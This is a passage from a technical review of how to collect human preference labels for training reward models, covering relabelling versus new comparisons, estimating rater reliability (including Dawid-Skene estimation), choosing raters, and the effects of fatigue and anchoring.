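Lin and colleagues' method, impact sampling, ranks repeated and new comparisons on one scale. For each candidate comparison, it trains the model once as if the next label were A and once as if it were B, and measures what share of the model's predictions would change in each case. The most successful version uses the larger share. If a comparison already has two votes for A, one vote for B would not change the majority, so the method calculates the effect of reversing the majority and divides it by three,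 the number of B votes needed.

In simulations with a 25% error rate, Lin and colleagues found that impact sampling trained significantly better classifiers than uncertainty sampling restricted to new items. With stored labels from real people, impact sampling did clearly better on sentences that each had ten labels, but its lead on galaxy images wasn't statistically significant.

The method is slow because it trains two models per candidate. Choosing 1,000 labels for the sentences took more than seven hours, or about 26 seconds each, roughly as long as a person needs to label one. *ActiveLab* (2023), a later relabelling method, left impact sampling out of its image experiments as too computationally demanding. Retraining a full reward model twice per candidate would take far longer.

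The information matrix offers an easier way to limit repeats, because each label on a comparison lowers the value of another label on it. In the earlier example with features for detail and length, starting from the weak prior, the first label on the comparison where output A is both more detailed and longer raises the determinant by 200%, the second by 67% and the third by 40%. If the estimated weights stay the same, D-optimal design switches after five labels to the comparison with a predicted score difference of 3. This calculation assumes that each label is an independent draw from the Bradley-Terry model, so it still overvalues repeats when raters share an error.

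### Newer evidence on spreading labels

MultiPref, a preference dataset, has the labels needed to test directly whether repeating comparisons or asking new ones produces a better reward model. Each pair has four labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from crowdworkers. A developer could train one reward model on 8,000 pairs with one label each and another on 2,000 pairs with all four, then compare them. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref but trains on one randomly chosen label per pair and tests against the majority, so it doesn't show which option is better.

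*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, sufficiently large budgets can favour labelling more items over relabelling. This result points in the same direction as the 2014 simulations.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used human emotion labels to compare the two strategies for predicting how a whole panel of raters would vote. Spreading a fixed budget across more items beat concentrating it on fewer at all 15 budget settings, and the difference was significant at 14. On the three datasets, a second extra vote on an item improved predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Training a reward model is a different task, but it also depends on covering a wide range of items.

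### What repetition cannot repair

The vote calculations assume independent errors. The table shows what happens to the error rate of a majority vote when that assumption fails.

| Cause of the errors | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater errs independently, 20% of the time | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Everyone errs on a tenth of comparisons; independent errors on the rest | 20% | 13.1% | 11.0% | 10% |
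| Everyone guesses on 64% of comparisons and is right on the rest | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% |

The first and third rows both produce 68% agreement, so a developer can't tell from agreement alone whether extra votes will help. Extra votes did help in OpenAI's summarisation data, so at least some of the variation there averages out. Errors from shared working conditions, such as tiredness at the end of a shift, won't average out if every vote is collected under those conditions.

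Majority votes also understate real differences in values. When 30% of raters want the model to ask for background first, as in the earlier example, their choice appears in 30% of single labels but only 16% of five-rater majorities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the estimated score difference rises from 0.85 to 1.6, although nobody's preference has changed. Majority votes exaggerate the difference in the same way when each careful rater wavers on a close call.

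A developer can train on every vote separately instead of on the majority answer. Sheng and colleagues tried a similar method, in which they included each item once for each different answer it received, weighted by the votes for that answer. When raters erred 40% of the time, this did at least as well as majority voting, but at 20% it had no advantage.

Keeping the votes separate preserves the proportions, but a single reward score still can't represent two groups who want different things. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows that, for reward models that adapt to individuals, more examples from the same raters leave an error that only more raters can reduce. Extra votes should therefore come from different people. Hidden repeats shown to the same rater are instead for measuring consistency.

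Adding raters doesn't guarantee consensus either. In simulated image labelling, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) found that gains in agreement flattened after six to eight raters, and that agreement fell when two sizable groups followed different conventions, even with more raters overall.

### Paying for different kinds of label

Instead of buying another vote, a developer can buy a better kind of label. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, divide a budget between true scores and cheaper preferences. Two AI models first predict a score for every item at no cost. For one unit, a rater says which prediction is closer to the truth. For ρ units, the developer gets the true score, which also reveals the closer prediction. If n₁ items get a true score and n₂ get only a preference, the budget B requires

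ρn₁ + n₂ ≤ B

Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL) uses an initial set of true scores to estimate how each kind of label would reduce the variance of the final statistical estimate. It then sets the probabilities that each remaining item receives a true score, a preference or nothing, to minimise that variance within the budget.

Preferences can't fully replace true scores. If the predictions are 15 and 18 and the rater says 15 is closer, the true score could be anything below 16.5. Dong and colleagues prove that when true scores contain information that preferences don't, the variance grows without limit as the share of true scores approaches zero.

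They also derive a condition under which preferences are worth buying, for a simpler version that assigns label types without looking at the item:

ρ > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃)

Dividing the information a true score adds to the free predictions by the information a preference adds gives the cost ratio above which the best plan includes preferences. If a true score adds 10 units and a preference adds 2, the best plan includes preferences whenever a true score costs more than five times as much as a preference.

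Dong and colleagues tested PCAL by estimating how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe" in 5,512 online requests that people had scored for politeness. When a true score cost 100 times as much as a preference, PCAL gave much narrower confidence intervals than methods that collected only true scores, and its intervals still contained the true value about as often as intended.

The researchers in this test computed the preferences from human scores instead of asking raters to choose between predictions, so the preferences contained no errors of their own. If raters erred 20% of the time and the two predictions were equally likely to be closer, a preference would add only about 36% as much information as an error-free one, and the threshold of five in the example would rise to about 14. The method also estimates one statistical quantity, not a reward model, and many comparisons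 of AI outputs have no true score to obtain. The nearest equivalent is often an expert's slow, careful judgement.

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) studied that kind of trade-off on five classification tasks, with good labels costing $1 each and weak ones $0.10. With $64 or less, buying only weak labels was best. Between $256 and $1,024, a mixture was best. Above that, only good labels were worth buying, because the developer could afford enough of them to bring the model close to its best performance.

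A developer can also ask raters a different question, such as which of several outputs is best. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends this when human labels are scarce, because each resulting comparison is more useful for training. It estimates that picking the best of N outputs takes at most log₂ N pairwise judgements, or three for eight outputs. That is too low, because a knockout tournament among eight outputs has three rounds but needs seven judgements. If raters err independently 20% of the time in each round, the best output wins all three rounds only 51% of the time.

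## Estimating rater reliability and choosing whom to ask

A developer needs to know a rater's error rate to decide how far to trust a label or whether to buy another. Error rates differ between raters, so the developer has to estimate each one while the labels come in. The developer can then use these estimates to choose which rater to ask, as well as which comparison to show. Most of the evidence on choosing raters comes from experiments with simulated raters.

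### Gold items and hidden repeats

The most direct method is to mix gold items, comparisons with a known answer, into a rater's queue without announcing them. A rater who gets 10 of 50 wrong has an estimated error rate of 20%. If the true rate is e and the rater sees n gold items, the standard error of the estimate is

√( e(1 − e) / n )

If a rater's true error rate is 20% and we estimate it from 50 gold items, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 31%. On a near-tie, a label from a rater with a 9% error rate carries nearly five times as much information as a label from a rater with a 31% error rate. Halving the standard error takes 200 gold items.

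With so few items, the whole team's error rates help in estimating one rater's. Suppose error rates across the team average 20% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one rater gets 30% of 50 gold items wrong. Weighting the team average and the rater's own result by their precision gives a best estimate of about 24% for that rater's error rate.

Gold items also need a trustworthy answer key. Developers are surest of the answer when one output is plainly better, so gold items tend to be easier than the close comparisons that active selection favours, and they can make raters look more accurate than they are. Errors in the key make raters look less accurate. If 5% of its answers are wrong, a rater who errs 20% of the time will appear to err 23%.

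Hidden repeats don't need an answer key, because the developer can use the formula given earlier to convert a rater's self-agreement into an error rate. At a true error rate of 20%, 50 repeated pairs give a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, about the same as 50 gold items. But a rater who has forgotten a guideline will still look consistent, and only a gold item that depends on that guideline would reveal the problem. Developers should spread both kinds of check across the session, since reliability can change during it.

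### How many checks to buy

Checking raters with gold items is worthwhile only if their error rates differ enough. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels to buy from two raters, gives each of them 50 gold items, and sends the remaining 900 comparisons to whoever did better. If their true error rates are 10% and 30%, the developer almost always picks the better rater and gets about 43% more information on near-ties than by skipping the checks and splitting all 1,000 comparisons evenly. If the rates are 18% and 22%, the developer picks the better rater only 69% of the time and gets about 5% less information than from the even split.

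The number of gold items should depend more on the number of raters than on the number of labels. Fifty gold items are 10% of the work of someone who gives 500 labels, but only 1% for someone who gives 5,000. A developer who only wants to catch people guessing at random needs fewer than fifty. Dropping anyone who gets at least 8 of 20 gold items wrong removes 87% of guessers, and wrongly removes 3% of raters whose true error rate is 20%.

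### Dawid-Skene estimation

When several people judge the same comparisons, the developer can estimate their accuracy without knowing the right answers. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene as one of the earliest to do this. The method estimates the right answers and each rater's error rates together. The full version allows a rater's error rate to depend on which output is better, but one rate per rater is enough if raters don't favour the left or right output.

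Suppose three raters judge the same 20 comparisons. All three agree on 10. Rater 1 is alone against the others on 2, rater 2 on 4 and rater 3 on 4. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Treat the majority answers as correct. Rater 1 then has an error rate of 10%, and raters 2 and 3 have 20% each.
2. Use these rates to reconsider each answer. Where rater 1 stood alone, the odds that rater 1 was right are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8)² = 9/16, a probability of 36%.
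3. Recalculate the error rates, counting each answer as right or wrong in proportion to its probability. Rater 1 now has an error rate of 11%, and the other two have 24%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

| Answers | Comparisons | Majority right, first pass | Majority right, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 10 | 99% | 99% |
| Rater 1 alone | 2 | 64% | 28% |
| Rater 2 alone | 4 | 90% | 95% |
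| Rater 3 alone | 4 | 90% | 95% |

On the fourth pass, rater 1's lone answers become more likely to be right than wrong. The final error rates are 5% for rater 1 and 28% for the others. Rater 1 agrees with each of the others on 14 comparisons, while the others agree with each other on only 12. If errors are independent, the best explanation is that rater 1 is the most accurate.

Twenty comparisons are far too few for this in practice. If rater 1 had disagreed with the other two once instead of twice, and all three had agreed on the other comparison, the method would have estimated rater 1's error rate at zero. More data doesn't help if the errors aren't independent. When raters 2 and 3 have both forgotten a guideline, they agree on the wrong answers, and the method overestimates the error rate of the rater who remembers it.

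The method also needs raters to judge the same comparisons, which conflicts with the previous section's case for collecting one label per comparison. A reward model trained on everyone's labels can avoid the need for this overlap. The developer can estimate each rater's reliability from how well their answers fit the model's predictions, then retrain the model with the new estimates.

### Updating reliability during training

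Erskine and colleagues estimated rater reliability while training agents to play simple games and to control blood glucose in simulated diabetes patients. Their four simulated raters judged single actions as right or wrong rather than comparing outputs, and were correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. If a rater is correct with probability C, each judgement shifts the log-odds that an action is the best one by ln(C / (1 − C)), which is 2.2, 1.4, 0.4 and −0.8 for these four. Because the fourth rater's value is negative, the method treats that rater's approval as evidence against the action.

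The researchers first tested reliability estimation with random questions, varying the rater's true accuracy from 80% down to 20%. Agents that estimated the rater's accuracy did well throughout. Agents that always assumed 80% did badly when that was wrong, but did better than the estimating agents when it was right.

The full method then asked for feedback on the actions whose quality was most uncertain, as measured by a form of entropy. For a simulated adult patient, the share of time with healthy glucose levels was 60.6% without feedback, 80.4% with feedback on random actions and 88.6% with feedback on uncertain ones. Most of the gain came from having feedback at all. In a taxi game, choosing questions by entropy made almost no difference. The researchers suggest this may be because many actions were equally acceptable, so uncertainty about them didn't matter. The method weighs the four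 raters' answers but doesn't choose which raters to ask.

### When a less consistent rater is more informative

When a developer can choose who rates, sending every comparison to the most consistent rater can be a mistake, as Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) show in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*. If output A is slightly better than B, a rater who never errs will pick A every time, which shows that A is better but not by how much. A rater who sometimes confuses outputs of similar quality will occasionally pick B, and the share of B answers indicates the size of the gap.

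The reliability number β, which multiplies the score difference d in the earlier error model, makes this precise. If a rater picks the better output with probability p, one answer carries this much information about d:

information = β² p(1 − p)

| β | Picks the better output, d = 0.5 | Information, d = 0.5 | Picks the better output, d = 2 | Information, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.06 | 73% | 0.05 |
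| 1 | 62% | 0.23 | 88% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.79 | 98% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 88% | 1.68 | 99.97% | 0.005 |

When the difference is 2, an answer from the rater with β = 1 carries about twenty times as much information as one from the rater with β = 4. When it is 0.5, an answer from the more consistent rater (β = 4) carries far more. The information peaks when βd is about 2.4, where the rater picks the worse output about 8% of the time.

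The result depends on raters making more errors as outputs get closer, following a logistic curve with a constant β that the developer knows. It fails for a rater who misclicks on a fixed share of comparisons, because a developer could imitate that rater by randomly flipping some labels from a rater who never misclicks, and random flips can't add information. If the developer has β wrong, the inferred gaps between outputs will be wrong too. For example, if a rater's β is 0.5 but the developer assumes it is 1, every difference will look half its true size.

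Barnett and colleagues tested their selection rule on 21 simulated raters, with β from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they were vegan-friendly. For each random pair of restaurants, the rule chose the rater whose answer would most reduce the expected error in the learned weights. Over 100 questions, it did better than always choosing the most consistent rater, always choosing the rater with β = 1, or choosing a rater at random. The rule chose consistent raters first, which quickly established which restaurant was better, and then less consistent raters to measure how much better it was.

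These conditions favoured inconsistent raters. The true weights ranged from −10 to 10, and the cleanliness and spiciness scores from 1 to 10, so a typical difference on one feature changed the total score by about 15 points. Even a rater with β = 1 almost never errs on a gap that large. People comparing AI outputs are already far less consistent, mostly agreeing 60% to 80% of the time in the studies described earlier. The pairs were also random, whereas a developer who can choose the comparison could give consistent raters closer pairs, where the table shows their answers are most informative.

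### The Hidden Utility Bandit

Barnett and colleagues' rule considers only the next question and ignores what raters cost. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, add costs, planning over many steps and the option of not asking anyone. They call their formulation the Hidden Utility Bandit. It has these parts:

- **Items** each have a value, or utility, that the system can't see.
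- **Arms** are options that produce random items, each with its own unknown mix.
- **Raters** share one set of values but differ in β and in price.
- **The state** consists of the items' true values and the arms' true mixes. It never changes, so the system only has to discover it.
- **An action** is either pulling an arm or asking a particular rater. Pulling an arm earns the value of the item it produces, but the system sees only the item. Asking a rater costs that rater's fee and returns a preference between two randomly chosen items.

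The system tries to maximise its total earnings, with later earnings counting for less. A question is worth its fee only if the answer could lead to better choices of arm.

Freedman and colleagues' solution, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), keeps a probability for each possible state. At every step it simulates many possible futures, including raters' possible answers and its own later actions. To estimate how a simulated future ends, it assumes it will keep pulling whichever arm then looks best. It takes the action with the highest average reward across the simulations, observes the result and updates the probabilities. With unlimited simulations, it would find the best action at each step.

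In the first test, a system recommended conferences to a student. The items were three types of paper, the arms were three conferences, and the raters were three professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Each day, the system could either make a recommendation or ask a professor. Across 20 versions of the problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, ATS earned more than methods that explored randomly for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then committed to one conference. It also learned the papers' values most accurately. When Freedman and colleagues let ATS decide when to ask but assigned the professor at random, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

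The competing methods relied on the middle professor's answers. With β = 0.01 and a gap of 8 points between two types of paper, that professor picks the better one only 52% of the time. The test therefore shows the value of avoiding a nearly useless rater, but provides little evidence about choosing among competent ones.

In the second test, the arms were two COVID-19 vaccines and no vaccine, the items were symptoms, and medical tests took the place of raters. Freedman and colleagues based the fees on real costs of $1.20 for a symptom survey, $42 for an antigen test and $62 for a PCR test. ATS identified the better vaccine with few tests. The methods with a fixed exploration period also identified it, but tested too much. ATS was designed to maximise earnings, but it earned slightly less than a method that chose arms at random and never paid for a test. That method learned nothing about which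 vaccine worked. ATS was the only method that did well at both earning and identifying the better vaccine.

Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate β. If two raters judge the same pair many times, the ratio of their log-odds of picking the better item equals the ratio of their β values. A rater who picks the better item 88% of the time (log-odds of 2) has twice the β of one who picks it 73% of the time (log-odds of 1). In simulations with true β values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, a quarter of the better rater's β, although they describe the estimates as accurate.

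ATS tracks every possible state, so it can't run on a full reward model without approximations. Its comparison of price and information is easier to apply. Suppose an expert errs 5% of the time and costs five times as much as a crowdworker who errs 25% of the time. By the information formula for constant error rates, the expert's label on a tie provides 3.2 times as much information as the crowdworker's, so crowdworkers are better value. On a comparison that careful raters would decide 90% to 10%, the expert's label provides 5.7 times as much information, which justifies the higher price.

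### Selecting the comparison and the rater together

ATS chooses raters but leaves the comparisons to chance. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents a method that chooses both. It extends D-optimal design by giving each rater a separate β for every topic. A comparison with feature difference x, judged by a rater with reliability β, adds

β² p(1 − p) x xᵀ

to the information matrix. At each step, the method picks the combination of comparison and rater that most increases the determinant. The researchers prove that the most consistent rater isn't always the most informative, in line with Barnett and colleagues' result. They suggest that people other than lawyers should therefore also judge legal answers. The theorem doesn't support that advice by itself, because it concerns how consistently raters follow one shared set of scores, not what different professions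 might notice.

In a simulation with 20 raters, 10,000 candidate comparisons and a budget of 1,000 labels, choosing the comparisons reduced error more than choosing the raters. The average error in the reward weights was 3.30 when both were random, 2.16 when the method chose only the raters, 1.48 when it chose only the comparisons and 1.25 when it chose both.

The results on the PRISM dataset were much closer. The researchers sorted raters into 14 groups and prompts into 22 topics, collected 5,000 labels in batches of 50 or 100, and used the resulting reward models to pick the best of several stored answers. With batches of 50, the answers picked using the joint method had an average human score of about 69.7 out of 100, compared with 68.7 for random selection. With batches of 100, the scores were 69.8 and 69.3. Choosing only comparisons did worse than random selection at both batch sizes.

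Before the selection began, the researchers estimated 308 reliability numbers, one for each of 14 groups on each of 22 topics. Spread evenly, 5,000 labels would provide only about 16 per number, so a developer without earlier data would struggle to copy the method. To make the numbers identifiable, the researchers set every group's reliability on the first topic to 1. Fixing one group's number would have been enough to set the scale, and fixing all 14 assumes that every group is equally reliable on that topic. Each PRISM comparison comes with one user's preference, so a label from another group may have had to come from the fitted model instead of a person.

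### Dividing work between people and AI raters

An AI rater can be one of the candidates, with a very low price and an error rate that varies by subject. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and automatic methods curated tens of millions more. Fewer than 20 trained raters worked over roughly nine months, and each pair took them between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, the human verification would cost at most $350,000.

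The researchers say human effort produced most of the improvement in the reward model, but they also report that the largest gains came in the automatic stage. Both can be true if the automatic stage worked well because of the earlier human labels, but the totals alone don't establish that.

A simple routing rule sends people the comparisons on which the AI rater is least confident. But an AI rater can be confidently wrong, and under this rule no person sees those comparisons. Developers can guard against this by also sending people a random sample of the confident cases, but the sample must be large because people make errors too. If the AI rater errs 5% of the time and people err 17% of the time, independently, they will disagree on about 20% of comparisons, mostly because of human errors. With a sample of 400 comparisons, the estimate of the AI rater's error rate has a standard error of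 3 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 3,700 comparisons.

Adding AI raters to a Dawid-Skene calculation is risky for a related reason. If the AI raters share biases, their agreement would raise their estimated accuracy and lower the estimates for the people who could have corrected them.

### Reliability and minority views

Many of these methods measure accuracy by agreement, so they can count an unusual preference as an error. Suppose nobody makes a mistake, but the earlier 70–30 split between direct answers and background questions decides 40% of the comparisons. With enough raters, Dawid-Skene will treat the majority's answers as correct and estimate a 40% error rate for everyone in the minority, which gives their votes almost no weight. If the split decided 60% of the comparisons, their estimated error rate would be 60%, and the method would count each of their votes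 in favour of the output they rejected.

Choosing raters can then make the problem worse, because people with low reliability scores get fewer questions. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β may be linked to seniority, education or cultural background, and that biased estimates could exclude important perspectives. Prices can have the same effect if experts from privileged groups charge more. Freedman and colleagues recommend fairness constraints on how many questions each group receives, and audits of the reliability estimates for demographic bias. But their model assumes that all raters share the same values, and they leave how to combine different values to social choice theory, the study of collective decisions.

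One reply is that ignoring reliability doesn't protect minorities either. If a fifth of raters guess at random, a 70–30 split in preferences becomes 66–34, which misrepresents both groups. Another is to judge raters only on things that don't depend on their values. Gold items can test whether someone read both answers or noticed a false date, and hidden repeats can test whether they give the same rating twice. Neither test is completely neutral, since selecting for consistency changed some of the verdicts in Ghafouri and colleagues' harm scores.

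A more thorough solution is to estimate reliability within each group and give the groups separate reward scores, though this requires more labels. Liu and colleagues argue that the developer first has to decide whether to estimate an average preference, a subgroup's preference, each person's preference, or a compromise that holds up across groups. That choice determines which answers count as errors. If a group does as well as everyone else on factual gold items and hidden repeats but scores badly in a joint estimate, the group probably disagrees with the majority, and asking it fewer questions would remove a real preference from the data.

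## Fatigue, time of day and anchoring within a session

Most methods for estimating reliability give each rater one score, or one per topic, but a rater's answers can change between the first hour of a session and the fourth. Very little of the evidence for such changes comes from comparisons of AI outputs.

### Rising scores at Bing

The most detailed study of raters' sessions is *The Crowd is Made of People* (2022), in which Thomas, Kazai and colleagues analysed several hundred thousand scores that raters gave to web pages in routine evaluations of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. For each search query, a rater scored a page on a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The raters had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a qualifying test, and auditors kept checking their work. Microsoft paid them by the hour, so they had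 little reason to rush. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among people with less training or more incentive to hurry.

They defined a session as a run of scores from one rater with no break longer than an hour. Cut-offs from 30 minutes to several hours gave similar results. The system showed queries and pages in random order, so pages late in a session should have been no better on average than early ones.

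Yet scores rose by 1.09 points for each hour of a session, or by 0.013 points for each score the rater had already given. Consecutive scores also grew more alike, and raters took 0.16 seconds less for each successive page. If the two estimates describe the same trend, raters scored about 84 pages an hour, or one every 43 seconds. At that rate, they would be taking 13 seconds less per page after an hour, almost a third less than at the start. The rise was small compared with the differences between raters, the middle half of whom spanned 13 points even after allowing for session length.

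Thomas and colleagues think it more likely that raters worked faster because they were putting in less effort than because they were getting better at the task, since the scores also converged on "good". Raters had to check a page's expertise, its fit to the user's location and other qualities, and a tired rater may find it easier to assume that a page is adequate.

That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure accuracy against time worked. A rater who began too harshly and gradually became fairer would produce the same rise. The 1.09-point shift in scores therefore can't be converted into an error rate. Thomas and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which boredom and fatigue increased during the work but had mixed effects on its quality.

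The study does report accuracy on gold items for a different question, whether switching between tasks makes raters less accurate. Across more than 300 million small tasks, accuracy fell by 0.3% for each additional kind of task a rater did in a day. Switching may not be the cause, since raters may change tasks because they are doing badly.

### Time of day

Scores also depended on the rater's local time. They ranged from 3.8 points below average to 2.7 above it, with the lowest scores between 2 and 6 a.m. and the highest in the morning and early afternoon. The pattern remained after Thomas and colleagues allowed for who was working, so harsher raters working at night do not fully explain it. The day of the week mattered less, moving scores by about a point in either direction.

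Two versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most. If raters judge one version's results before dawn and the other's at lunchtime, the second can score higher just because of the time of day.

The effect of session length also depends on the time of day. During the working day, scores rose as a session went on, but late at night they fell. A correction that assumes raters always become more lenient as they tire would adjust late-night scores in the wrong direction. The size of the interaction is hard to interpret because Thomas and colleagues report that the session effect was 23 times higher at 8am and 5pm but don't give the baseline. If the baseline were the overall average of 1.09 points an hour, scores would rise by 25 points an hour at those times, which isn't believable.

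### Anchoring on the first score

Anchoring means that an early judgement influences later ones. For each session, Thomas and colleagues recorded the first score and calculated how much more or less often than usual each score appeared afterwards. These changes are relative, so +9% means a score was 9% more common than usual.

| First score | Later "bad" | Later "fair" | Later "good" | Later "excellent" | Later "perfect" |
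|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9% | −3% | −5% | −3% | −14% |
| Fair | +7% | −7% | 0% | −3% | −18% |
| Good | −2% | −6% | +7% | −3% | −6% |
| Excellent | −2% | +6% | −5% | +5% | −9% |
| Perfect | −13% | +10% | +3% | +4% | +47% |

Except for "fair", which raters seldom used, each score was more common later in sessions that opened with it. The table alone doesn't establish anchoring, because a generous rater is more likely both to start with "perfect" and to use it later, even if the first page has no influence.

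The order of the scores gives better evidence. The second score in a session was the most likely to match the first, the third was less likely to, and the match rate levelled off some time after the tenth. A rater's general generosity wouldn't fade over ten pages, so it can't explain this pattern.

Anchoring can also push scores away from those of earlier items. In an experiment by Scholer and others, described by Thomas and colleagues, raters who first saw 20 high-quality documents scored the next 28 about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale than raters who first saw 20 low-quality ones. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found effects in both directions across three datasets. A developer therefore can't remove anchoring by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of each item that follows a good one. Thomas and colleagues suggest mixing queries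 within a session, so that raters are less tempted to judge each page against the previous one.

Familiarity also raised scores. A page scored half a point higher for each time the rater had already seen its website, or about 2 points higher on the site's fifth appearance than on its first. Raters who see many outputs from the same language model might similarly come to like its style.

### What carries over to comparisons

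If tiredness adds a point to the score a rater would give any output, it adds a point to both sides of a comparison and the choice stays the same. Comparisons seem to remove some of the differences between raters' habits. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of extreme scores that experts gave ranged from 10% to 81%. In the study's comparisons, the share won by the item labelled A varied much less, from 52.8% to 70.0%. However, some experts never declared a tie, while one declared a tie in more than a quarter of comparisons.

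Errors from reduced effort don't cancel out in the same way. A rater who stops reading carefully may miss a mistake in one output, or choose based on a shortcut such as length or position.

Bing's own comparisons show a position bias in favor of the page on the left. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 novice raters two pages of search results that were identical except that one had a neon green background that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. Among experienced raters judging about 5,000 ordinary pairs, putting a page on the left increased preference for it by about 2%.

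Developers can keep position bias from favouring one model by randomly swapping the sides on which the outputs appear, but some individual labels will still be wrong. If raters choose the left output out of habit in 10% of comparisons, about 5% of the labels will be wrong. Thomas and colleagues suggest that order effects may be stronger in tired raters, but they didn't test this for position bias.

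### Whether accuracy falls

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) expected people who did the same small tasks for weeks to get worse at them. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, they examined nine million labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks. Raters had described parts of images, written questions and answers about images, or checked whether other people's questions and answers were right. The researchers judged accuracy by the majority verdict of other raters, which matched the researchers' own verdict in 98.2% of a sample of 1,000 items.

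They followed the raters who had completed at least 100 tasks, which takes five hours or more:

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy barely changed. Raters who checked answers also became about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per answer to under 3.4, and agreed with the majority no less often. So speeding up isn't by itself a sign of fatigue, which weakens one part of the argument from Bing's data.

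Descriptions and questions became slightly more repetitive over time, and a few raters ended up writing generic sentences that would fit almost any image. Accuracy didn't fall, because these sentences were correct. A rater comparing AI outputs could similarly adopt a simple rule that is usually right, such as choosing the longer answer.

Hata and colleagues also tested whether people do only as much as they need to get paid. They randomly assigned 1,134 raters to a task that required either 96% or 70% accuracy on recent gold items, and told only half of them how they were doing. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, so people didn't adjust their effort to the standard. When the standard was high and visible, 200 of the 267 raters stopped working after they fell below it.

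This consistency helps developers identify good raters early. Accuracy on a rater's first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when predicting the group average for everyone.

None of this rules out fatigue within a session. Hata and colleagues measured how far a rater was through weeks or months of work, not how long it had been since a break. If accuracy fell every afternoon and recovered overnight, each stage of those months would include both fresh and tired hours, and the long-term trend would be flat. Raters could also stop whenever they liked, which Hata and colleagues suggest is one reason fatigue didn't appear. Someone assigned a four-hour shift of three-minute comparisons is less free to stop and has a harder task.

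*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) found that as people labelled more statements, they became slightly less likely to call one hateful or offensive. This may have been due to fatigue, but they may also have become used to unpleasant language or learned what the worst examples looked like. We can't tell from the trend whether the earlier or later labels were better.

The order of questions about a single item can also affect ratings. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Beck and others in which raters judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Raters labelled 46.6% of the tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Developers who ask separately about helpfulness and safety could see similar differences.

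*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports hourly fatigue figures for comparisons of AI outputs. Du divided 15 professional raters into three groups of five. One group chose the better output, another used a five-point scale, and the third used sliders to express support for and opposition to each output. "Quality degradation" was 0.08 per hour for the first group, 0.06 for the second and 0.03 for the third.

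These figures are too weak to use in planning a session. Du doesn't define quality here, so 0.08 could mean a loss of eight percentage points of accuracy or an 8% fall in some other measure. The paper gives no session length or margin of error. With five people per group, one rater who tired easily could account for much of the difference. The description of the sample is also contradictory, since it has all groups judging the same examples but only a 20% overlap between groups.

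Other preference studies take precautions against fatigue without measuring it. *SIPO* (2025), which presents a training method for models that generate images or video, shuffled the order of 200 comparisons separately for each group of raters and let the raters take breaks. Shuffling spreads the errors raters make late in a session over different comparisons, though it doesn't make the raters less tired.

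### Error as a function of time worked

A developer can replace a rater's constant error rate with one that depends on t, the hours since the last proper break. A simple version is

ln( e / (1 − e) ) = a + bt

Here a sets the error rate of a rested rater and b sets how quickly it rises. Using the log-odds on the left keeps e between 0 and 1. If the error rate goes from 15% to 25% over four hours, a is −1.73 and b is 0.16, and the formula predicts 19.5% after two hours. The developer can add terms for the comparison's difficulty and the local time. Bing's results suggest letting b vary with the time of day.

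To see what such a rise costs, suppose two reward models are equally plausible and a careful rater's answer would settle which is right. The answer is then worth 1 bit, and the label of a rater with error rate e is worth

information = 1 − h(e)

where h is the entropy function from earlier. The label is worth 0.39 bits when the error rate is 15% and 0.19 bits when it is 25%. A rise of ten percentage points halves the value of each label, though the price stays the same.

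Detecting the rise requires gold items at both ends of the session. For the difference between 15% and 25% to be twice its standard error, the developer needs about 126 gold items early in the session and 126 late. No single rater could judge that many in one session, but a team of 25 would need about five early and five late per person. This gives an average for the team rather than a separate curve for each rater.

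Reading speed is an easier signal to collect. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging labels that come from unusually fast reading. Practice also makes raters faster, as Hata and colleagues found, so a developer who sees a sudden speed-up should give the rater a few extra gold items before discarding any labels.

### When a break pays

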